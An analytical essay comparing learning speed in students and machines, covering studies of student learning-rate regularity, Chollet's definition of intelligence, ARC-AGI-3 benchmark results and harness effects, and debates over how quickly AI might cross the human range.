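Learning speed is easier to compare among people than among different animals, because people are the same species and can follow the same instructions. But if one student gets an A in algebra and another gets a C, the first may have learned faster or may have known more to begin with. Final grades don't show which explanation is correct.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, tried to separate them using records from online courses, educational games and tutoring programs. The 27 datasets covered about 1.3 million observations of 6,946 learners, from late primary school to college, who were studying mathematics, science and languages. The programs recorded every attempt at every exercise, and each exercise was labelled with the skill it required.

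Their model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × T

where p is the chance that student i gets an exercise on skill k right at the first try, and T is the number of times the student has already practised that skill. The left side is the log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The first bracket gives the starting point, which is the sum of an overall average θ, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket gives the gain from each attempt, divided up in the same way.

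A typical student started at about 65 per cent correct and gained roughly 0.1 log odds per attempt. At that rate, a student reaches 79 per cent after seven attempts, which is close to the 80 per cent that Koedinger and colleagues count as mastery. Students differed greatly in where they started, from about 55 per cent correct in the lower half to 75 per cent in the upper half, but much less in how much they gained per attempt.

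In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues found almost the same pattern among 7,161 users of Campus AI, an app that uses a language model to write its exercises. The table shows how many attempts a student needs to reach 80 per cent. In the first two rows, only the starting point changes, and in the last two, only the learning rate changes.

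| Student | Koedinger and colleagues | Beauchesne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the 25th percentile | 13 | 12.2 |
| Start at the 75th percentile | 4 | 2.8 |
| Learning rate at the 25th percentile | 8 | 8.3 |
| Learning rate at the 75th percentile | 7 | 7.0 |

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (2024) reported similar results for over 15,000 users of MATHia, a mathematics tutor sold by their employer, Carnegie Learning. Across the six topics, students at the 75th percentile gained about 1.04 to 1.3 times as much per attempt as students at the 25th.

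*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* examined more than 612,000 interactions by chemistry students in two-year colleges. It reports that students weaker in mathematics started lower on the more mathematical topics but learned at almost the same rate as everyone else.

Koedinger and colleagues conclude that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn. Nobody has explained why the learning rates are so similar. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) mentions one untested proposal, that students draw on different kinds of general background knowledge and so reach similar rates in different ways.

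### Which attempts the model counts

In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original results. After they changed which attempts went into the model, the learning rates looked less regular.

The original model fits one straight line, on the log-odds scale, to all of a student's attempts at a skill, whether there are five or three hundred. But practice curves usually flatten. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, the share of correct answers about a given musical pitch rose from 65.6 per cent on the first attempt to 70.4 on the fifth, but only to 72.7 on the thirtieth. A line through the first five attempts is therefore much steeper than a line through all thirty, even for the same student. Many tutoring programs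 also move students on as soon as they master a skill, so the length of a student's record depends partly on how fast that student learns.

A few long records can dominate the result. In one college statistics course, the 14 per cent of records with more than ten attempts contained 77 per cent of the observations.

Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill in the 20 datasets where this was feasible. The spread in starting knowledge fell by a median of 1.5 per cent, while the spread in learning rates rose in 18 of the 20, by a median of 118 per cent. They then divided nine datasets into short and long records and analysed each group separately. In all nine, learning rates varied more among the short records.

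In the long records from a middle-school geometry course with 123 students, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 1.2 times as much per attempt as a student one standard deviation below it. In the short records, the ratio was 2.0. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the larger figure is the true one, since both come from the same simplified model, and they consider it an open question how much students differ. That seems right, because large differences in starting knowledge are well established, but the finding that students learn at nearly the same rate depends on a choice about data that nobody had tested before.

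The replications do not settle this. The Campus AI app chooses exercises with little regard to how well a student is doing, which removes one of the problems. But its median user practised only three skills, probably with about twenty attempts in total. When a student has so few attempts, the model pulls their estimate towards the average, which makes students look more alike than they are. Simpson and colleagues suggest a better test using some MATHia lessons that give every student the same number of attempts, where they would expect learning rates to vary more.

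### What counts as one skill

The model also depends on how analysts divide a course into skills. Koedinger and colleagues discuss problems such as 2 × 8 − 30 and 30 − 2 × 8. Both require a multiplication and then a subtraction, but a student who always works from left to right will get the first right and the second wrong. If an analyst counts the multiplications as one skill, a student who moves from the first kind of problem to the second will seem to stop learning. If the analyst counts them as two, the student has mastered one and is just beginning the other.

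Koedinger and colleagues chose the division that best predicted students' answers. But the tool they describe for comparing divisions uses a simpler model in which all students learn at the same rate. This may have favoured divisions that make students look alike, though probably not by much.

Simpson and colleagues tried every available division for five of the original datasets and considered the differences small. This is fair for the three geometry datasets, but in a college computer science course, the gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from 0.010 to 0.105 depending on the division. Koedinger and colleagues had reported a gap of 0.047.

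Measuring learning one small skill at a time can obscure another kind of fast learning. Suppose one student sees that subtracting a negative number works the same way in arithmetic, algebra and physics, while another learns it separately in each subject. The first student will start the second and third skills at a higher level, and the model will record this as better starting knowledge.

### How the scale decides who learned more

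Suppose that one student starts at 55 per cent correct and another at 75, and that each gains 0.1 log odds per attempt. After ten attempts the first is at 77 per cent and the second at 89. By the model's measure, they learned equally fast. The first learned faster if we count percentage points gained (22 against 14), but the second learned faster if we count the share of errors eliminated (56 per cent against 49).

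All three measures describe the same answers. Log odds are a reasonable choice, because moving from 90 to 95 per cent is usually harder than moving from 50 to 55. But calling two students "equally fast" compares the sizes of their gains, which requires an interval scale. Counting the attempts needed to reach 80 per cent avoids this problem. By that measure, one student needs about 12 attempts and the other about 3.

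### What students learn before the first exercise

The tutoring programs measured "starting knowledge" after students had usually had a lecture or a reading on the topic. Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that this makes the main conclusion unreliable. Some students understand a method after one demonstration, and others need a dozen examples. The model counts what a student learned from the demonstration as prior knowledge and measures only later learning.

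This objection is strong because it would hold even if everybody gained the same amount from each exercise. Testing both before and after the lecture would show how much of the difference comes from the lecture.

Skycak also describes a boy he taught, who got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 practice problems. Five students in Skycak's accelerated class did about 4,000 each and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The difference is large but hard to interpret, because the boy had already spent an hour a week for three years talking about mathematics with Skycak.

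His other complaint, that students at the 75th percentile learn twice as fast as those at the 25th, seems exaggerated. The original study's typical gain of 0.09 log odds and typical gap of 0.018 imply a ratio of about 1.2. Correcting for the pull towards the average would raise this to roughly 1.5.

Good teaching may also make students' learning speeds more alike. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* quotes Carvalho, who co-wrote the 2023 study, as saying that all the datasets came from systems that create favourable conditions for learning. The programs correct errors at once, explain on request and show the right answer if necessary. A student with a bad textbook and no teacher has to decide what to practise and find his own mistakes, and students might differ much more in how well they do this. The results are therefore good evidence about learning with this kind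 of help, but little evidence about learning alone.

### Intelligence scores and learning speed

Research on intelligence tests seems at first to contradict the tutoring studies. Koedinger and colleagues cite a National Academy of Sciences report that says high-ability students learn faster than others, but they note that the report gives no evidence for this.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether people who learn faster score higher on intelligence tests. In the 1940s the psychologist Herbert Woodrow found that people's gains from practice had little to do with their intelligence scores. But gains are a noisy measure, because each is the difference between two uncertain scores. In 2009 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues used a more demanding memory task, in which people responded to a word by pressing a key and had to learn which word followed each combination of word and key.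 People who learned these combinations faster had higher g scores, even after the researchers accounted for working memory and processing speed.

Phillip Ackerman's work in the 1980s suggests how both results could be right. He found that general ability predicts performance best when a task is new, and that its influence tends to shrink as people practise a task whose rules stay the same. If so, g matters most while people are working out what to do, and students in the tutoring studies do that largely during the lecture. They then practise a narrow skill with a program that corrects them, and g might make little difference at that stage. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require intelligence scores for a group of students and records of their learning that begin before the first lesson.

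### Fast learners and fast-learned tasks

In the original analysis, learning rates differed far more between skills than between students. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.132 for skills and 0.018 for students. A rather slow student practising an easily learned skill would gain about four times as much per attempt as a rather fast student practising one that is learned slowly. Lee and colleagues found a smaller contrast when they limited the number of attempts, and in some datasets students then varied as much as skills or more. On either analysis, the number of attempts a student needs is weak evidence about the student unless others have practised the same skill.

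The model cannot show whether some students are fast learners in general, because it applies a single adjustment, δᵢ, to all of a student's skills. If Anna learns fractions quickly and graphs slowly, and Ben does the reverse, the model may give them the same learning rate, as it would if both learned everything at an average pace. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to estimate each student's speed separately for different skills and check whether the speeds are correlated, as Matzel did with his mice.

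The number of attempts needed to learn a task allows exact comparisons on that task, but combining the numbers over several tasks requires weights, just as with test scores. A bee may need fewer attempts than a child to connect a scent with sugar, but it will never learn to talk, so even with weights, its average would have no number for talking.

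## Learning speed compared between humans and machines

Comparing a person with a machine raises a problem that does not come up with bees and infants, because a developer can prepare the machine for the test. The developer can give a program a million practice games or write good moves directly into its code. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that unlimited practice or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" any level of skill, so we can learn little about intelligence from a high score alone.

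Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and somebody who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. In Deep Blue's case, the programmers did most of the learning. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence in a machine only if the task itself consists of acquiring new skills.

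He therefore separates a learner, which has the intelligence, from the program it produces, which has the skill. A procedure that trains neural networks to play video games is an "intelligent system" in his sense, and a finished network that plays one of those games is a "skill program". He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise.

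### The terms of Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula for a system's intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value somebody places on solving it. C is one possible course of practice that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. A system that succeeds half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

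The other three terms compare amounts of information with the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system already contains at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that practice provides. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program still missing after combining the starting system with the simplest program that gets everything right during practice.

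Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true". If the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", this rule fails. A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed.

By this formula, all three bakers score zero on the oven. The setting that was right during practice is still right in the test, so they don't need to generalise. Learning speed in the ordinary sense is therefore only part of what Chollet wants to measure.

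The formula also lowers a learner's score for what it knew beforehand. Two learners might reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.5. One starts with 10 per cent of the solution and gets 40 per cent from practice, while the other starts with 40 per cent and gets 10. The second needs only a quarter as much experience, but both have a GD / (P + E) of 1.

Only some of these terms can be measured. Testers can measure skill directly and estimate the probability of success by training the system many times. Chollet calls the choice of the values ω subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give tasks that matter to people a high value and all others none. The remaining terms, GD, P and E, depend on the shortest program for a task, which no general method can find. Legg and Hutter's K has the same problem. Testers can count examples or hours of practice, but that count differs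 from E because E excludes whatever was irrelevant or already known.

Chollet intends this definition mainly as a guide for designing tests, not as the only correct one. A tester can choose tasks that need only knowledge everybody has, then measure skill after very little practice. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, works this way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

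*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that intelligence is only the efficiency of acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right. A doctor who recognises a rare disease from long experience may learn nothing new, but most people would still call the diagnosis intelligent.

### Atari games and children's words

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the picture on the screen. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The human testers had about two hours of practice, so DQN had more than 460 times as much.

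Other researchers then set a limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human testers' scores on average within that limit, which closed the gap in hours of play after six years. It still did worse than the testers on some games.

Other measures of the same contest give different results. The two hours do not include the computing EfficientZero used to go over its recorded play many times and calculate imagined continuations. The testers also already knew that ladders are for climbing and that skulls are probably dangerous, which the program had to learn from the score. Chollet's accounting treats such knowledge as priors, which were large for the testers and very small for the program.

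The gap in language is far larger. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at two tokens to a word, that is 180,000 times as many words as the child hears. But the models also learned dozens of languages, programming and a good deal of medicine, so the ratio doesn't compare how much language each needs to learn the same things.

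The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, makes the comparison fairer by limiting entrants to 100 million words. In 2024 the winning entry combined two standard ways of training a language model, and entries that used more computing power generally scored higher. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baseline models. In 2025 the organisers also limited computing power, and some entries still beat the best methods of earlier years. This is good evidence that models can learn more from the same words. However, the tests mostly cover grammar and fairly simple understanding, which is only a small part of what a twelve-year-old can do with language.

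Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things a learner might use efficiently. Learners can rank differently depending on the measure, which is why AlphaZero looks like a fast learner when measured by time but a slow one when measured by the number of games.

### Evolution, upbringing and pre-training

Chollet thinks evolution passes on rather little information, though people sometimes argue that it gives a newborn hundreds of millions of years of training. He thinks this information covers only features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He names four kinds of innate knowledge: objects and how they move, agents and their goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Other primates share most of this knowledge.

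The size of the human genome partly supports him. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. But a little information can still save a lot of learning. Achille and Soatto calculate that ten useful bits make a search about a thousand times faster, and evolution had a long time to select useful bits.

What else to count depends on the question. Someone measuring the efficiency of a training procedure should count everything the model has learned from since its weights (its adjustable values) were random, and compare it with a child from birth. Someone measuring how quickly a finished model picks up a new game should compare it with an adult, and treat both the model's training and the adult's upbringing as priors. Counting a model's entire training text but only an adult's afternoon of practice exaggerates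 how slowly the model learns, and counting only a page of instructions for the model but a child's whole education has the opposite effect.

Chollet's own rules make the second comparison awkward. He writes that a test like his should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a language model's reading gives it far more than the four kinds of innate knowledge. It may even have seen the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC, it presented the grids as numbers without saying which colour each stood for. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that ARC data were well represented in the model's training.

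A finished model also learns differently from a model in training. Training changes the weights, but when somebody explains a new card game to a chatbot, the weights stay the same and the model works from the explanation in its prompt. It can pick up the rules from a single example this way, but it loses them when the text is gone, unless an added memory system restores them. A person who learns the game can usually still play it days later. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore uses "skill acquisition" only for what a model infers within one puzzle, and examines whether the model can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

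### Games without instructions

By 2026 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on the first ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March of that year, replaces them with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

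In the game cd82, for example, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a target picture. By its fourth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that one key turned the container, and by its sixth, that another poured paint. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the model never combined the two facts into a plan.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt. The often repeated claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person could solve them all.

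The score depends on the number of actions. If a level takes the human baseline h actions and a model a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above full marks. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent. Testers stop a model that has used five times the human number, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

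ARC Prize adapted its way of measuring human play from work on game learning in the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum's laboratory (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as equivalent to learning efficiency. The two are related, but even a player who already knows the game needs some actions to complete it. If an expert needs 30 actions, a first-time human 50 and a model 100, the model took twice as many actions as the first-time human. But if both played perfectly once they understood the level, the human used 20 actions to learn it and the model used 70, which is 3.5 times as many.

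At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. It learned very little, but the score does not show exactly how little, because the formula can give the same score to very different performances. Opus could have earned 0.50 per cent by finishing only the first level of every five-level game, with about 3.7 times as many actions as people, or by finishing only the first level of one game in 13, with as many actions as people.

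Small changes in the rules also affected the order of the models. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists the first published results, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37 per cent and Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25. Those scores used the second-best human player as the baseline. ARC Prize later switched to the median player so that one lucky run would matter less, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In the revised table, Opus leads with 0.50 and Gemini has 0.40. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20, which an easier baseline cannot explain, so something else must have changed too.

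### Why the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common failures. Models saw what an action did but did not work out the general rule, which was Opus's mistake with the paint. They also mistook one game for another. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Its prior knowledge of video games slowed it down, because it spent its moves testing the wrong hypotheses. Finally, models sometimes finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

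The format of the games may have mattered too. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people. The same model had scored below 1 per cent on the private grid games, so some of its gap with people on those games was probably due to difficulty with pictures and space rather than slow learning. The comparison is rough, because it covers only five games and the public games are easier than the private ones.

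Results also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied the strategy for the first game, a clear case of buying skill in Chollet's sense.

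### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and total costs on the 55 semi-private games for different amounts of reasoning.

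| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Within each harness, the test cost less to run when the model reasoned more, because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves and so makes fewer requests. A learner can therefore use more computation to take fewer actions, and the score counts only the actions.

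The harnesses use the same model and differ mainly in memory. Working with the Standard harness is a little like playing a game while forgetting one's thoughts after every move and continuing from written notes. The human testers faced no such restriction, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends the Standard results for comparisons with other models. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in those results, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

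GPT-5.6 Sol had also done better when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it reached 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling, but a rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent would be nearly fivefold, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet responded that developers may use general settings available to all customers, but not a harness built for the benchmark.

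Astra learned these games faster than people, measured by the number of actions taken. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. R&D World notes that these figures come from the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 per cent rather than the better-known 99.9. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because ARC Prize had rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

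People still cost far less than machines. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. The energy gap is probably much larger. A brain uses about 20 watts, so eight minutes of play takes less than 3 watt-hours. If even 1 per cent of Astra's $340 paid for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine used more than 10,000 times as much energy as the brain.

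We cannot tell from the results how much of Astra's speed came from its training. The private games differ from the public ones, so it could not simply have memorised the solutions. But a developer can train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and we could not detect this from the score. A person who had spent years on such games would also learn a new one quickly.

The games are also an unusually easy environment to learn in. They respond at once, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a wrong move does little harm. Learning from noisy reports or slow experiments takes different skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* makes a similar point about the gap between closed puzzles and the open-ended world, and The Next Web quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI". In its announcement, OpenAI claims "effectively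 reaching human parity on the benchmark", which is accurate when measured in actions, as long as the claim is limited to the benchmark.

### Speed of adaptation instead of generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) proposes that the field give up general intelligence as its goal and pursue fast adaptation instead. It defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new tasks.

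Part of their case is that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that humans seem general to themselves because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do, such as finding their way by echoes.

LeCun had already argued publicly that humans are specialised. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. Hassabis argued that brains are general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

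Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer to an argument that assumes unlimited resources, since a ZX81 with enough added memory and time could also run any program, and nobody would call it extremely general. But their own argument has a similar weakness, because nearly all possible problems are arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs that nobody will ever need to solve. If these count equally with useful problems, every finite mind is narrow, including any SAI. Hassabis and LeCun disagree largely about which tasks and which limits to count.

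Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists beat generalists when resources are limited, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold illustrates specialisation well but not adaptation, because it cannot learn to fold laundry at all. It is what Chollet calls a skill program, and the adaptable system was the group of researchers who built it.

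The strongest part of the proposal is the goal of a system that can specialize when necessary. A hospital might prefer a model that learns its procedures in a day to one that already knows a little about every hospital. Such a system is still general in the sense most people care about if it can learn nearly any useful job.

### Whether adaptation speed is one number

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that performance-based definitions of AGI require an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas a learning-based definition has a clear measure, speed. But a learner always adapts to some particular task, so testing learning speed also requires a list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the list to tasks with "utility" and leave others to define utility. Defining it is the same decision as choosing ω in Chollet's formula.

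Even on a single task, which learner is faster may depend on the accuracy required. One student might need 10 examples to reach 80 per cent correct and 1,000 to reach 95 per cent, while another needs 50 and 100. The first student is faster if a rough grasp of the subject is enough, but the second is faster if the work demands higher accuracy, as a pilot's does.

Comparing learning speed across several tasks also requires choosing a type of average, and that choice can change which learner looks faster even when every task has equal weight. Suppose one machine learns a card game in 1 hour and a warehouse job in 100, while another takes 10 hours for each. The first takes 50.5 hours on average and the second takes 10, so the second looks about five times as fast. If we average speeds instead, the first learns 0.505 tasks per hour and the second 0.1, so the first looks about five times as fast.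 The geometric mean is 10 hours for both.

The difference is even greater when a machine can never learn one of the tasks. Its average learning time is then infinite, while its average learning speed only includes a zero. A score based on speeds could therefore rank a machine first even if it could never learn the warehouse job.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines adaptability by how few settings a person has to choose for a system, provided that it still performs well on varied tasks. By this definition, a slow learner that needs no human help could rank above a fast one that engineers must adjust for every new job. Kriuk also proposes a profile on several axes, including how well a system transfers what it has learned.

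One learner dominates another in speed if it reaches every standard on every task with fewer examples. It is then faster however the results are combined, so, as with test scores, there is no need to choose an average. Astra comes close to dominating the median first-time player, having used fewer actions on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, but the same run would compare worse with that player on cost.

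## What a single scale does to AI forecasts

A scale of intelligence can be used to forecast AI progress once someone adds a rate of progress. If AI moves along Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein at a fairly steady speed, and humans occupy only a short stretch of it, AI should cross the human range quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, and might then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

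Alexander once found the argument very convincing, and thought the game of Go supported it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

The argument compares distances, so it needs more than the order of mouse, chimpanzee and human, and the distances have to be in the right unit. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, distinguishes how well a mind performs from how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well. Only the second can be used to predict how long AI will take to get from one level to another. Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein because their brains are so alike. But AI Impacts points out that brain-dead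 people often have brains very similar to those of living people, and that doesn't make it easy to get a machine from the first group's level to the second's.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes the speed of progress as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with intelligence, and intelligence grows exponentially. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth is faster still, and mathematically intelligence can become infinite on a particular date.

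One of Bostrom's curves goes to infinity at 18 months. He adds that recalcitrance would rise as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The table uses a simple curve of this kind, I = 1/(1 − t/18), where t is the time in months. The last column converts each value of I into a score out of 100 with the formula 100 × (1 − 1/I).

| Months | Intelligence, I | Same machine, score out of 100 |
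|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 50 |
| 16.2 | 10 | 90 |
| 17.82 | 100 | 99 |

Both columns describe one machine with the same abilities on each date, and rank its successive versions in the same order. Yet the first explodes, while the second rises by the same amount every month. With only an ordinal scale, nobody could say which description is right, so the equation predicts nothing until someone specifies what I measures.

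Davis made a related objection in his review of the book. He expected Bostrom to defend the single number as a simplification, but thought the argument depends on it rather strongly. Without it, he wrote, there is much less reason to expect a quick step from human to superhuman intelligence. Davis accepted that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between man and mouse. But he denied that this settles how long each gap will take to cross, because researchers know less about the rare processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those all people share.

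MIRI replies that the single number isn't essential, and that Bostrom offers his equations "for illustration only". It prefers the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument. If people can build systems that are better at programming than people are, those systems can build even better programmers. If programming ability correlates with other reasoning abilities, those abilities should also grow explosively unless something prevents it.

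This reply successfully defends the claim that AI might improve itself, and the positive correlations between benchmarks give some support to the idea that its other abilities would improve too. The reply gives much less support to the claim about speed, which is the one Davis criticized. Chalmers's version works equally well if the growth takes decades, and MIRI lists decades, months and hours as possibilities.

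### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts tested the fast-crossing argument by looking at tasks on which machines had already gone from weak to excellent human performance.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
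| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess is the most informative case because its Elo ratings are close to an interval scale. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 per cent, whether the players are beginners or champions. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs rose from about 800 points in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, when they passed the best human rating, and reached 3,558 in 2020. They gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and 47 a year above it. The comparison is rough because human and machine ratings come from different player pools, but there was no sudden change near the human level.

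Some of the dates are guesses. The chess rating for 1957 comes from a book that gives no source for it. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) infers beginner-level play in 1956 partly from a demonstration to IBM's shareholders that reportedly raised the share price. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with programmers and its end date on a win against one strong professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has no firm starting date either. Even if the dates are wrong by a few years, these crossings took decades, not a day.

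Classifying photographs is the exception. Machines spent much longer below the human range than inside it, as Yudkowsky's line would suggest, though the range is poorly defined for this task. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five people, whose median error was 19 per cent, and its expert level from one practised annotator, whose error was 5.1 per cent. Programs took more than 14 years to reach the beginner level.

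The sample is also biased towards tasks on which computers were slow to cross the range of human ability. A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* remarks that people arrange contests with computers only where both sides have a chance. Computers passed everybody at arithmetic so fast that nobody kept a rating list. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to extend the list of tasks, but developers compare some programs only with experts, which leaves no record of when those programs passed a beginner.

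### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander was persuaded by the slow crossings and looked for reasons why people might differ so much. AI Impacts had suggested harmful mutations. Every generation acquires new ones, and they can make a brain work worse without changing its design, just as removing a random part can ruin a machine. This explains why people vary, but Alexander objected that it does not explain why the variation should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

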